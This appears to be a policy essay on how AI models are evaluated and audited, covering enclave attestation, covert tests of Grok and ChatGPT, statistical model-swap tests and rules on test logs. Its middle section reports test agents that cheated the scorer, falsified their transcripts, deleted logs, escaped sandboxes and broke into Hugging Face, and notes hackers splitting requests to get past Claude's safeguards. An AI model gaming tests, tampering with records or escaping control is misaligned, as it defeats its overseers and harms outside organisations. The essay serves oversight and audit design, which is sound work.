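The pilot's attestation didn't prove that evaluators tested the same model that Google offers the public, though an attestation could in principle do so. Trask and colleagues list only software layers as measured, and Google streamed the weights into the enclave during startup. The signed hashes identify the program that loaded the weights, but not the weights themselves. If Google had used the same program to load a more cautious version of Gemini, the hashes would have been the same.

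Trask and colleagues speculate that if a highly capable model tried to change its own weights during a test, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. The measurements they describe wouldn't be enough for this. The enclave would also have to hash the weights and keep checking them during the run, because a hash taken at the start can't reveal a later change.

Hashing the weights once would be fairly easy and would give each tested model a fingerprint. Showing that the public product uses the same weights would be harder. Google could publish the fingerprint, but customers would still have to trust that its ordinary servers were running the same file. *Attestable Audits* points out that customers can use attestation to check that they are talking to a service inside an enclave. If the public model also ran in an enclave, and its attestation included the fingerprint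 of its weights, customers could compare that fingerprint with the published one.

Even matching fingerprints wouldn't guarantee the same behaviour, because a chatbot's answers also depend on its hidden instructions, its filters and the rules that pass some requests to other models. A developer might also serve the public a compressed copy of the weights to save money. That copy would have a completely different fingerprint, though its answers might be almost the same.

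A statistical check could avoid some of these problems. The evaluator would collect the public service's answers to ordinary questions and send them to the enclave, which would calculate how likely the tested weights were to have produced them. The method in *API-TAIL* works roughly like this, and an enclave would let an evaluator apply it to a closed model without seeing the weights. If the tested model would have given nearly the same answers as the public one to 95 of 100 harmless questions in January but only 40 in March, the developer would need to explain the drop.

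The developer would have trouble evading this check, because the questions could come from many ordinary accounts and needn't look like a test. The developer could still give the right answers to harmless questions and use a different model for dangerous ones, so the evaluator would also need to ask some dangerous questions. The evaluator would have to send these through the public service, where the developer could read them.

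## Undercover tests of public chatbots

Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot without telling its developer. The test prompts arrive mixed in with those of ordinary users, just as examiners send disguised samples to drug-testing laboratories. A news agency and a campaign group have tested Grok and ChatGPT this way.

### Nine reporters test Grok

On 14 January 2026, the social media platform X announced restrictions to stop its chatbot, Grok, from undressing real people in images, according to Kapoor's *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026). Nine reporters then tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026).

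The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the fullest account of the test. The reporters uploaded photos of themselves and each other, fully clothed, and asked Grok to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They told Grok that the people were friends, colleagues or strangers who hadn't consented.

Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%). In 31 of the 45 cases, the reporter had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 of the 45, the reporter had said that the purpose was to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, Grok produced such images for 29 of 43 requests (67%).

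The drop may be due to chance, which alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in ten. X and xAI, the company that develops Grok, didn't say whether they had changed anything between the two rounds. Only the first round was fully covert, because Reuters first asked the companies for comment five days before the second, so they knew by then that reporters were testing Grok. The second round was still useful because some of the earlier requests may have reached Grok before the restrictions took full effect, which couldn't explain its responses two weeks later.

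Grok didn't produce the images in the other 24 cases, but it called the request inappropriate in only seven of them. Sometimes it gave no response, a generic error message or an image of somebody else. Some of these failures may have been faults rather than refusals, so the figure of 24 probably overstates how well Grok's safeguards worked.

The reporters also sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which all declined. Their refusals show that a chatbot could have recognised the requests as harmful. xAI didn't answer detailed questions and repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

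Grok's public account on X was no longer producing sexualised images in the same large numbers, but the separate chatbot still was. Testing only public posts, where X had promised to block such images, would have made the restrictions look much more effective than they were.

### Three invented teenagers

In August 2025, the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate published *Fake friend*, a similar test of what ChatGPT tells teenagers. Researchers registered accounts for three invented 13-year-olds and used them for conversations about mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse. They recorded conversations of up to two hours and found that ChatGPT produced harmful content within minutes of registration. Users under 18 were supposed to have a parent's consent, but ChatGPT did not check ages or record consent.

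Associated Press journalists reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. They reported, in PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, that ChatGPT typically warned against a risky activity and then gave a detailed, personalised plan for it. The researchers also repeated their prompts on a larger scale and classed more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous. Imran Ahmed, who runs the organisation, called ChatGPT's safeguards "completely ineffective". That overstates the evidence, since the chatbot usually gave warnings and many of its responses weren't dangerous. OpenAI replied that it was still refining how ChatGPT recognises and responds to sensitive situations, according to Global News.

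Vilcarino (2025) reports in Education Week that each invented teenager had 20 set prompts. The researchers would get 1,200 responses by sending each of the 60 prompts 20 times. Repetition helps measure how reliably ChatGPT gives a harmful answer to these prompts, but is little help in predicting its answers to others. If each prompt nearly always got the same kind of answer, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, compared with 3 points for 1,200 different prompts. Even the larger margin is valid only if the researchers picked their prompts at random from everything a teenager might ask on these subjects. The Center for Countering Digital Hate campaigns for policy changes and had good reason to concentrate on dangerous questions. Its result is strong evidence that ChatGPT could fail vulnerable teenagers, but not that half of teenagers' conversations were harmful.

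### What an ordinary account can reveal

In declared tests, evaluators often examine a model apart from the product built around it. Covert evaluators with ordinary accounts can test the whole product, including its filters. For example, no test of the model alone could have found the missing age check, which was a fault in ChatGPT's registration process. Covert evaluators also test the public version directly, so they don't have to prove that the public gets the tested version, whereas Google would have had to prove this after the enclave pilot.

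Neither study compared its results with those from an account the developer knew belonged to an evaluator, so neither shows that xAI or OpenAI would have treated a known evaluator any better.

A covert evaluator also can't test the model without its filters. If a chatbot refuses to help with a cyberattack, the evaluator doesn't learn whether the underlying model could have helped. To measure that, the evaluator still needs a helpful-only version, which only the developer can supply.

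Results can also go out of date quickly, because a company can change its product without telling anyone. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook, during which the site's algorithm changed without notice.

### When a company knows the questions

A covert evaluator reveals its questions to the developer when it puts them to the chatbot. Godinot and colleagues describe a similar case, uncovered by Reuters in 2025, in which Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public ad library for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they used, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads it found. The regulators then saw fewer scams, and Meta avoided the cost of checking its advertisers systematically. A chatbot's developer could similarly patch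 its model after reading about a covert test.

A company that recognises an audit while it is running can give the auditor different answers from those it gives its customers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proves that an auditor can't prevent this by checking whether the answers look plausible if the company knows what the auditor considers plausible. If there is a model that would pass the audit and that the auditor would believe to be genuine, the company can use it to answer the audit and keep serving its customers another one.

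A company may be able to pass an audit by falsifying very few answers. Suppose an auditor asks a lender's model about 200 men and 200 women, and allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points between their approval rates. The model approves 120 men (60%) and 98 women (49%), a gap of 11 points, so it should fail. If the lender changes two of the women's rejections to approvals, the gap falls to 10 points and the model passes. Godinot and colleagues prove that the lender must change at least (d − ε) × n answers, where d is the true gap, ε is the allowed gap and n is the size of the smaller group. In this example, that is (0.11 − 0.10) × 200 = 2.

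Auditors can plant questions whose true answers they already know, for example because they have put them to the company's public service. If the company falsifies m of N answers and the auditor has planted k questions, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − q × m/N)^k,

where q is the chance that the company fails to recognise a planted question. With 20 planted questions that the company can't recognise, the auditor has only a 10% chance of catching two false answers out of 400, but an 88% chance of catching 40.

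Godinot and colleagues therefore try to force a cheating company to falsify more answers. In their protocol, the company answers many more questions than the auditor needs. The auditor then collects only the answers it needs using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up entries in a database without revealing which ones. The company doesn't know which answers will count, so it has to falsify many more to be confident of passing. Unlike an undercover test, this one is declared and requires the company's cooperation.

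The planted questions could come from a covert test. An evaluator could ask them from an ordinary account in March, repeat them in a declared test in April and compare the answers. One answer to each question is enough for a model that approves loans, but a chatbot can word its answer differently every time, so the evaluator needs many answers and a statistical test to compare them.

### Checking whether two services run the same model

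Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe such a test. The evaluator sends the same prompts to two services several times and measures how similar the answers are. If both services run the same model with the same settings, an answer from one should resemble an answer from the other as closely as two answers from the same service resemble each other. The test calculates

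D = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).

Suppose the prompt is "Name a fruit", and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Service A returns "apple" 70% of the time and "pear" 30%, while B returns "apple" 40% of the time and "pear" 60%. Two answers from A match 58% of the time, two from B match 52% of the time, and an answer from A matches one from B 46% of the time. D is therefore 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18. If B also returned "apple" 70% of the time, D would be 0. For longer answers, the researchers count the positions at which two texts have the same word fragment or character.

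Even two identical services will give a D slightly different from 0 by chance. To allow for this, the evaluator can shuffle the answers from the two services together, split them at random and recalculate D, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real D is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the evaluator flags a difference. The evaluator will then wrongly flag identical services about 5% of the time.

The test used 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers to each, and detected a range of altered models with a median success rate of 77.4%. The alterations included compressing the weights to save money and adding a hidden watermark to the text. The test always detected a complete change of model, except between Meta's Llama models, where it succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

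Gao and colleagues used a stricter version on 31 commercial services that offered four Llama models in summer 2024. It flagged 11 of them, when chance would explain about one at most. No audit cost more than a dollar. A flag doesn't prove fraud, because a provider might compress a model or mishandle its settings without meaning to deceive anyone. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers in the study and one of the few with no flagged services. The researchers disclosed the connection and kept the results from all the providers until publication.

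*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) later used the same test on unofficial resellers of well-known models. One reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed statistically from those of OpenAI's own versions. According to the study, passing the test doesn't prove that a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the answers it samples.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that uses much shorter answers. Each of its five prompts asks the model to choose from a small set of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models asked for a random number tend to pick some numbers more often than others, and the most common picks differ between models. The evaluator collects 1,000 answers to each prompt from a trusted service and 50 from the suspect one, then compares how often each option appears.

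For each prompt, a standard chi-squared test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing such a large difference if the two services were the same. The method then combines the five p-values so that one very low value can be enough to conclude that the services differ. If one prompt has a p-value of 0.0001 and the other four have 0.5, the combined value is 0.0005, far below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

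The researchers tried every pairing of 16 models. For the four claimed models whose error rates they examined most closely, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. This figure averages one honest service with 15 swapped ones, so it can obscure how often the test falsely accuses an honest service. A test that caught every swap but falsely accused the honest service 5% of the time would still average 99.7%.

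Both methods need only the text of the answers, so evaluators can use them on closed models. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that also needs the model's weights. Evaluators generate 100 answers to each prompt with a local copy of the model, score these and the service's single answer by how predictable their words are, and see where the service's answer ranks. If the service runs the same model, every rank should be equally likely. A provider could easily notice somebody asking for a colour 50 times, but this test can use ordinary user questions and send each only once.

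| Test | What the evaluator needs | Requests to the suspect service | False alarms | Swaps detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from a trusted service | 250 | 5% by design | All changes of model, but about 75% within the Llama family |
| Zhu and colleagues | The weights | 100 | 5% by design | 39–64% for heavily compressed models, 5–13% for lightly compressed ones, averaged over all rates of substitution |
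| Miao and colleagues | Answers from a trusted service | 250 | 5% by design | Nearly all changes of model |
| *API-TAIL* | The weights | 200 | At most 6.9% on 26 honest services | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, when the provider swaps one request in ten |

Partial swaps are much harder to detect than complete ones. *API-TAIL* reports that the tests from Gao's and Zhu's teams, once adjusted to tolerate honest differences in settings, never detected a provider that made the swap on 10% of requests. The paper's own test did better, but in one of its 16 settings it also never detected such a provider.

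An evaluator can compare answers from its declared account with answers from an ordinary one without a trusted service, because it only has to check whether the two sets match. Both accounts must use the same product, because Miao and colleagues found that even small changes in settings can make a test show a difference when the model is the same. The evaluator should also repeat the test before accusing anyone, since one honest developer in 20 will fail the first time.

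A developer that recognises the comparison can defeat it by giving both accounts the same model for those prompts. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concludes that no software method yet works reliably against a determined provider. Ordinary-looking prompts make cheating harder, but Zhu and colleagues haven't tried their method against a provider that knows how it works.

### Whether evaluators are allowed to test in secret

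Some contracts forbid testing altogether. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that almost signed a licence for an AI product that forbade any "test or review". The clause may have been standard wording that nobody had thought much about, and the company dropped it in last-minute negotiations. Ordinary users can't negotiate the terms they have to accept before opening a chatbot account.

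Ho and colleagues propose that bans on testing be unenforceable in US government contracts for AI that affects people's rights or safety. The government generally reserves the right to inspect what it buys, and its guidance on buying AI already calls for regular independent evaluation. The proposal would help an agency that had bought a chatbot, but it wouldn't protect a reporter or campaign group with an ordinary account.

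A developer can also stop a test by suspending the tester's account. It may do this without meaning to obstruct research, because a tester who asks for forbidden images looks just like a user who wants them. Evaluators might avoid the most serious subjects to keep their accounts.

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a safe harbour for evaluators who act in good faith. Developers would promise not to sue evaluators who followed rules on testing and reporting, or suspend their accounts. Independent bodies such as universities could vet the evaluators to keep criminals from claiming the protection.

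Vetting would spoil a covert test if the developer learned which accounts belonged to researchers. The independent body could instead keep the list of accounts secret until the test ended. In the meantime, the developer would treat these accounts like any others and might suspend some, so the evaluator would need spares. The developer would restore the suspended accounts once the body vouched for them.

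A developer's promise can't protect evaluators from criminal law. In Britain, for example, people can be prosecuted for creating sexualised images of others without consent. Reuters used photos of its own reporters and didn't ask for nudity or explicit sex acts, which American legislation could have covered. This was sensible, but it means the test couldn't show whether Grok would have produced worse images.

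Developers have fair objections to undisclosed testing. They can't tell a tester posing as a suicidal teenager from a real one, and may spend time trying to help someone who doesn't exist. If the evaluator never shares its prompts, developers can't check the result or fix the problem it found. Developers also screen accounts for rivals who copy a model by training on its answers, and an evaluator that sends thousands of prompts from new accounts can look much like one of these rivals.

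These arguments support disclosing undercover tests soon afterwards more than they support banning them. An evaluator that finds a dangerous fault could report it privately, give the developer a fixed period to repair it and then publish. Any retest would need new prompts.

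## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in and the case for logging everything

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running commands and reading the results. OpenAI had put the agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep them off the open internet. It had also switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. Nobody had asked them to attack a real company. Investigators could later work out much of what the agents did, and why, because OpenAI had kept records of the test.

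### What the records revealed

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study the records at its offices for six days. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had a copy of a message board with more than 70,000 messages and files, which the agents had improvised inside a shared software store. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's commands, the results and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works).

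In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program through one particular weakness. Some of the tasks seem impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents that couldn't solve their tasks found each other while looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The messages show that one agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group.

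The chains of thought gave the best evidence of motive. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scoring program and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, though METR had no time to check these labels closely. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. They believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the answer improperly, so they wanted to learn how to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

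OpenAI's account puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions. The message board supports METR's reading, because by 10 July most messages were about ways to trick the scorer. The transcripts suggest that no agent warned a human, though METR's search found between three and six that considered doing so.

### What was missing

METR began with about 80 transcripts and then got about 200 more. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took random messages from the board and found that most of their authors were missing from this set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR tested the combined set with another 100 random messages and found the exact action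 behind 93 and a likely author for six more.

METR discovered from the larger set that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an investigator who accepted the developer's first selection would have missed. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained commands whose recorded results were fake. The cases METR found were small, obvious trials, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

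Most transcripts also lacked a little of the agent's activity, partly because resets had wiped it. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the machines running the software store, so the agents could have altered the messages before they were copied. METR thinks this is unlikely. Agents also deleted log files inside their sandboxes, but this didn't affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately. Logs of a test like this are much more useful if the model can't access them.

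The records were also too long for three people to read. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but wasn't confident that it would have caught any.

### Who could read the records

The visiting researchers couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. They also couldn't question the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. The agreed questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were adequate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the chains of thought. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment, but admits it was conscious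 of not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from its own records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company also brought in outside forensic specialists and told the police. Such records can show what an intruder did on the company's servers, but not what it was thinking. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI connected it with its own test. OpenAI had found stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. The public learned which software the agents had escaped through only when OpenAI named it (Fortune, 2026).

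Having the records didn't stop the attack. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and OpenAI's staff traced it to ExploitGym and an earlier version of the message board. They advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of the software store. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking tests two days later. It says the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the June alert also reached the right people, and they let the test continue.

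### When the test causes the harm

The Hugging Face break-in was not the only case in which a test meant to find dangers did damage itself. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during hacking tests because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reports that Anthropic later found a fourth case.

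Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them (Fortune, 2026). Investigators therefore can't count on the victim having useful records. Anthropic found these incidents in a later review, which would have been much harder if it had deleted the transcripts.

Suppose an outside evaluator ran a hacking test on a closed model and the developer stored nothing. The evaluator would still have the agent's commands and their results, because its own program would be running the sandbox. But developers commonly show customers only a summary of the chain of thought, so the full version, which is the best evidence of why the agent acted as it did, would be lost. The remaining records would also belong to the evaluator, whose mistake might have caused the harm. An enclave that deletes everything when it shuts down is less of a problem for a test like AVERI's, in which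 the model only answered questions.

Even a full transcript may not identify the victims. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model uploaded a package to a public software library and 15 outside systems downloaded it, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The model had no information about any of those systems.

The Hugging Face case is strong evidence for keeping records of tests in which a model can act on other computers. It is weaker evidence against hiding tests from developers, because OpenAI was running the test itself. OpenAI's training staff did have a good reason to study what happened. A review of earlier training runs found that the models had been rewarded for cheating and had cheated more often as training went on. But that review used OpenAI's own training records, and an outside evaluator's secret questions would have added little to it.

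### Misuse, theft and copying

Developers also log ordinary use to catch people who misuse their models. In 2025, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. According to the think tank CFR, they got past its safeguards by splitting the attack into small requests that each looked legitimate. A filter that read one prompt at a time could easily have missed this. *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* reports that Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them. Anthropic keeps prompts for 30 days to catch this kind of misuse.

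Prompts can also fail to reveal an intruder. Tom's Hardware reports that a group with unauthorised access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model asked it only for simple tasks, such as building websites, to avoid attention. Records of who was connecting, and from where, would have been a better clue. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since introduced a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This suggests that at least some monitoring can work without storing customers' prompts in the usual way.

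A developer can look for theft of its model's weights without reading any prompts. Five hundred answers of 1,000 words each come to about 3 megabytes, while a model with a trillion weights takes about 2,000 gigabytes. A thief who sent out one gigabyte a day to avoid notice would need five and a half years. OpenAI says it now monitors its research network for unusual volumes of data and other signs of theft.

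Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, is harder to spot. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. American developers therefore have a reason to screen new accounts and watch for groups that behave alike.

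For example, a company that wanted five million answers in 30 days, at 500 per account per day, would need about 333 accounts. Shared payment details or similar timing could link the accounts without anyone reading the prompts, though reading a sample would help confirm the link. If an evaluator sends 500 questions from one new account, that account looks like one of the 333 on its first day. The difference should be easier to see on the second day, when the evaluator has stopped and the other accounts haven't.

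### Agreed limits and legal deadlines

Developers also want to check that outside evaluators do only what they agreed to do. In Anthropic's case, it would have been useful to know that a supposedly offline machine was contacting the internet, and a network monitor could have detected this without seeing any test questions. U.S. Representative Casar's office has asked Anthropic how it will catch such incidents in real time and not only in a later review. But if an evaluator has agreed to test only some subjects, such as chemistry and not biology, someone has to read the prompts to check, though that could be an independent reviewer.

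Developers must also report some incidents by a legal deadline. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), since January 2026 California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require them to do so within 72 hours. If both laws had covered the Hugging Face break-in and the reporting period had started on 20 July, the deadline would have been 23 July in New York and 4 August in California.

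OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, so it could probably have sent a short report in time. But METR's researchers did not arrive until 29 July, and on 4 August they still had transcripts covering only about 30% of the activity. A developer therefore needs quick access to enough records to say what happened and who was affected, while a full explanation can take weeks. If the deadline starts with discovery, it may never start for a developer that keeps no records, because that developer may never discover the incident.

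### Cathedral's unannounced test of Anthropic

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party business software and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and staff messages about advanced models. Cathedral was testing Anthropic's security rather than Claude's behaviour, but any covert evaluator could face a dispute like the one that followed.

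Cathedral had worked under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which lets outsiders look for security flaws if they follow certain rules. It says it looked at as little data as possible, in line with good research practice, and that its findings should be a warning to American companies.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but not customers' conversations, source code or model weights. It says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day and notified federal officials. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, adds that Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of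 the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it did. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Post and thought Cathedral had found significant problems that Anthropic could have managed better.

Both sides could be right about their main points, since a tester can find a real weakness and still break the rules. Anthropic's records of which accounts opened which files could help settle whether Cathedral disclosed everything, but an outsider would need to examine them because Anthropic is a party to the dispute. A company that detects an intruder should cut off access without waiting to find out who is responsible. A bug bounty programme gives testers permission in advance, but it doesn't help a monitor tell them from criminals while they are at work.

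### Which purpose needs which record

As in the first section's table, E marks evidence and R marks inference.

| Purpose | Records needed | Immediate access? | Needed by the training team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing a test that caused harm | Prompts, answers, chains of thought and network records (E) | No, though stopping the test requires live alerts (E) | Partly: to find the cause in training, but not to see an outsider's questions (R) |
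| Detecting misuse | Prompts, linked by account (E) | Yes, for an automated monitor (R) | No (R) |
| Detecting intruders and unauthorised users | Account and access records (R) | Yes (E) | No (R) |
| Detecting weight theft | Traffic and access records (R) | Yes (R) | No (R) |
| Detecting large-scale copying | Account and traffic records, then a sample of prompts (R) | Within days (R) | No (R) |
| Checking evaluators' limits | Network records if the model can act on other computers, prompts if the limit is on subject (R) | Yes in the first case, no in the second (R) | No (R) |
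| Meeting reporting deadlines | Enough of either kind to describe the incident (R) | Within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California (E) | No (R) |

Most of these purposes are therefore compatible with hiding a test's questions from the developer, because account and traffic records don't reveal them. Misuse detection is the least compatible, because it depends on reading prompts as they arrive.

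### Five hundred biology prompts

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a public chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon, and tests it just as a real attacker might. The evaluator opens an ordinary account under an invented name and sends 500 prompts over two days, starting with textbook questions and moving towards dangerous ones. When the chatbot refuses, the evaluator rewords the request.

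The developer's monitor has to estimate the chance that the account belongs to an attacker. By Bayes' rule,

odds of an attacker after reading the prompts = odds before × P(prompts | attacker) / P(prompts | evaluator).

Suppose one in ten accounts sending hundreds of such prompts belongs to an attacker and the other nine to evaluators. The odds that a given account belongs to an attacker are then 1 to 9. If an attacker would be five times as likely as an evaluator to write these particular prompts, the odds rise to 5 to 9, or a 36% chance. But a good evaluator imitates attackers as closely as possible, and the more realistic the test, the further that ratio falls from 5 toward 1. When it is about 1, the prompts reveal almost nothing about who sent them, and the chance stays at about 10% however carefully the monitor reads them.

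A 10% chance of helping with a biological attack is far too high to ignore, so the developer should suspend the account. If it does so after 40 prompts, the evaluator learns that the safeguard against repeated dangerous requests works, which is useful, but doesn't learn how the chatbot would have answered the other 460. The evaluator could send ten prompts from each of 50 accounts, but attackers also do this, and a developer that linked the accounts would have even more reason for alarm.

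The developer can't agree to ignore prompts from evaluators it doesn't know about, because attackers would benefit from the same exemption. The evaluator therefore has to accept that the misuse team may read its questions within minutes. The greater risk to later tests is that the misuse team may then pass the questions on as examples for training the next model to refuse. That would be a sensible use of an attacker's prompts, but it would spoil the evaluator's. The misuse team needs to see the prompts on the day they arrive to stop the account, but it can do this without sharing them with the training team.

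## Contracts and rules that limit what developers do with test logs

A developer that keeps logs for security can promise not to use evaluators' prompts for anything else. The main written promise of this kind is in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The code bars them from storing or analysing an outside evaluator's test data before a model's release unless the evaluator agrees.

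### One rule before release and another after

The Code's safety chapter is meant for developers of the most advanced models. It covers "systemic" risks, chiefly weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks and mass manipulation. Signatories must assess these risks before they put a model on the European market, and outside evaluators must normally do part of the testing.

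The stricter rule, in Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers tests by outside evaluators. Signatories promise not to undermine these tests by "storing and/or analysing inputs and/or outputs from test runs" without the evaluator's express permission. That permission is the only exception to the rule, but a developer can skip outside testing if the new model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one.

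Measure 3.5 sets a looser rule for models after release. Developers may read and store outside evaluators' results, but only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and they still can't train a model on the prompts or answers without permission. The same measure makes it harder to swap versions, because signatories must give some evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards.

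The looser rule doesn't prevent selective patching. The developer can't train on the prompts that made a released model misbehave, but it could program a filter to block exactly those prompts, and the Code lists filters among its examples of safety measures. The Commission might not accept that such a filter reduces the risk.

The stricter rule has the opposite problem. Read literally, it rules out the records that investigators needed after the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Code's preamble, information about a serious incident may be lost or overwritten before a company learns of it, and records should be kept in advance. An evaluator can reconcile the rule with the need for records by letting the developer store the test data but look at it only if something goes wrong. That seems a sensible default for any test in which a model can act on other computers.

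Measure 3.5 also contains a version of the safe harbour that Longpre and others proposed. Signatories promise not to retaliate against evaluators who avoid disrupting the service, misusing personal data, endangering the public or using their findings to make threats. Evaluators must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. But the company selects these evaluators from applicants, so a reporter with an ordinary account probably isn't protected. A developer also can't ask a covert evaluator for permission to store their prompts, because it thinks the evaluator is a customer.

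### Who has signed, and what happens if they break the rules

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot aren't on the list. Many of the 21 don't make models advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply. The Code's lead drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to that chapter.

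The AI Act is binding, and the Commission accepts the Code as one way to show compliance with it. Companies that haven't signed the Code can show compliance in other ways, which need not include its rules on test data. If a signatory secretly studied an evaluator's prompts, the Commission could probably fine the company only if it showed that the company had also broken the Act, for example by assessing its risks badly.

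The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act against these developers since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that the office asked, among other things, how developers allow independent outside testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests as part of an investigation into the summer's break-ins.

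Lawyers disagree about whether the Office's powers reach models that are still in testing. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around putting things on the market. The Commission says developers' obligations run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. The disagreement matters for test logs because the stricter rule protecting evaluators applies before release. If the sceptical lawyers are right, the Commission is least able to enforce that rule at that stage.

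### Terms proposed by auditors and terms used by OpenAI

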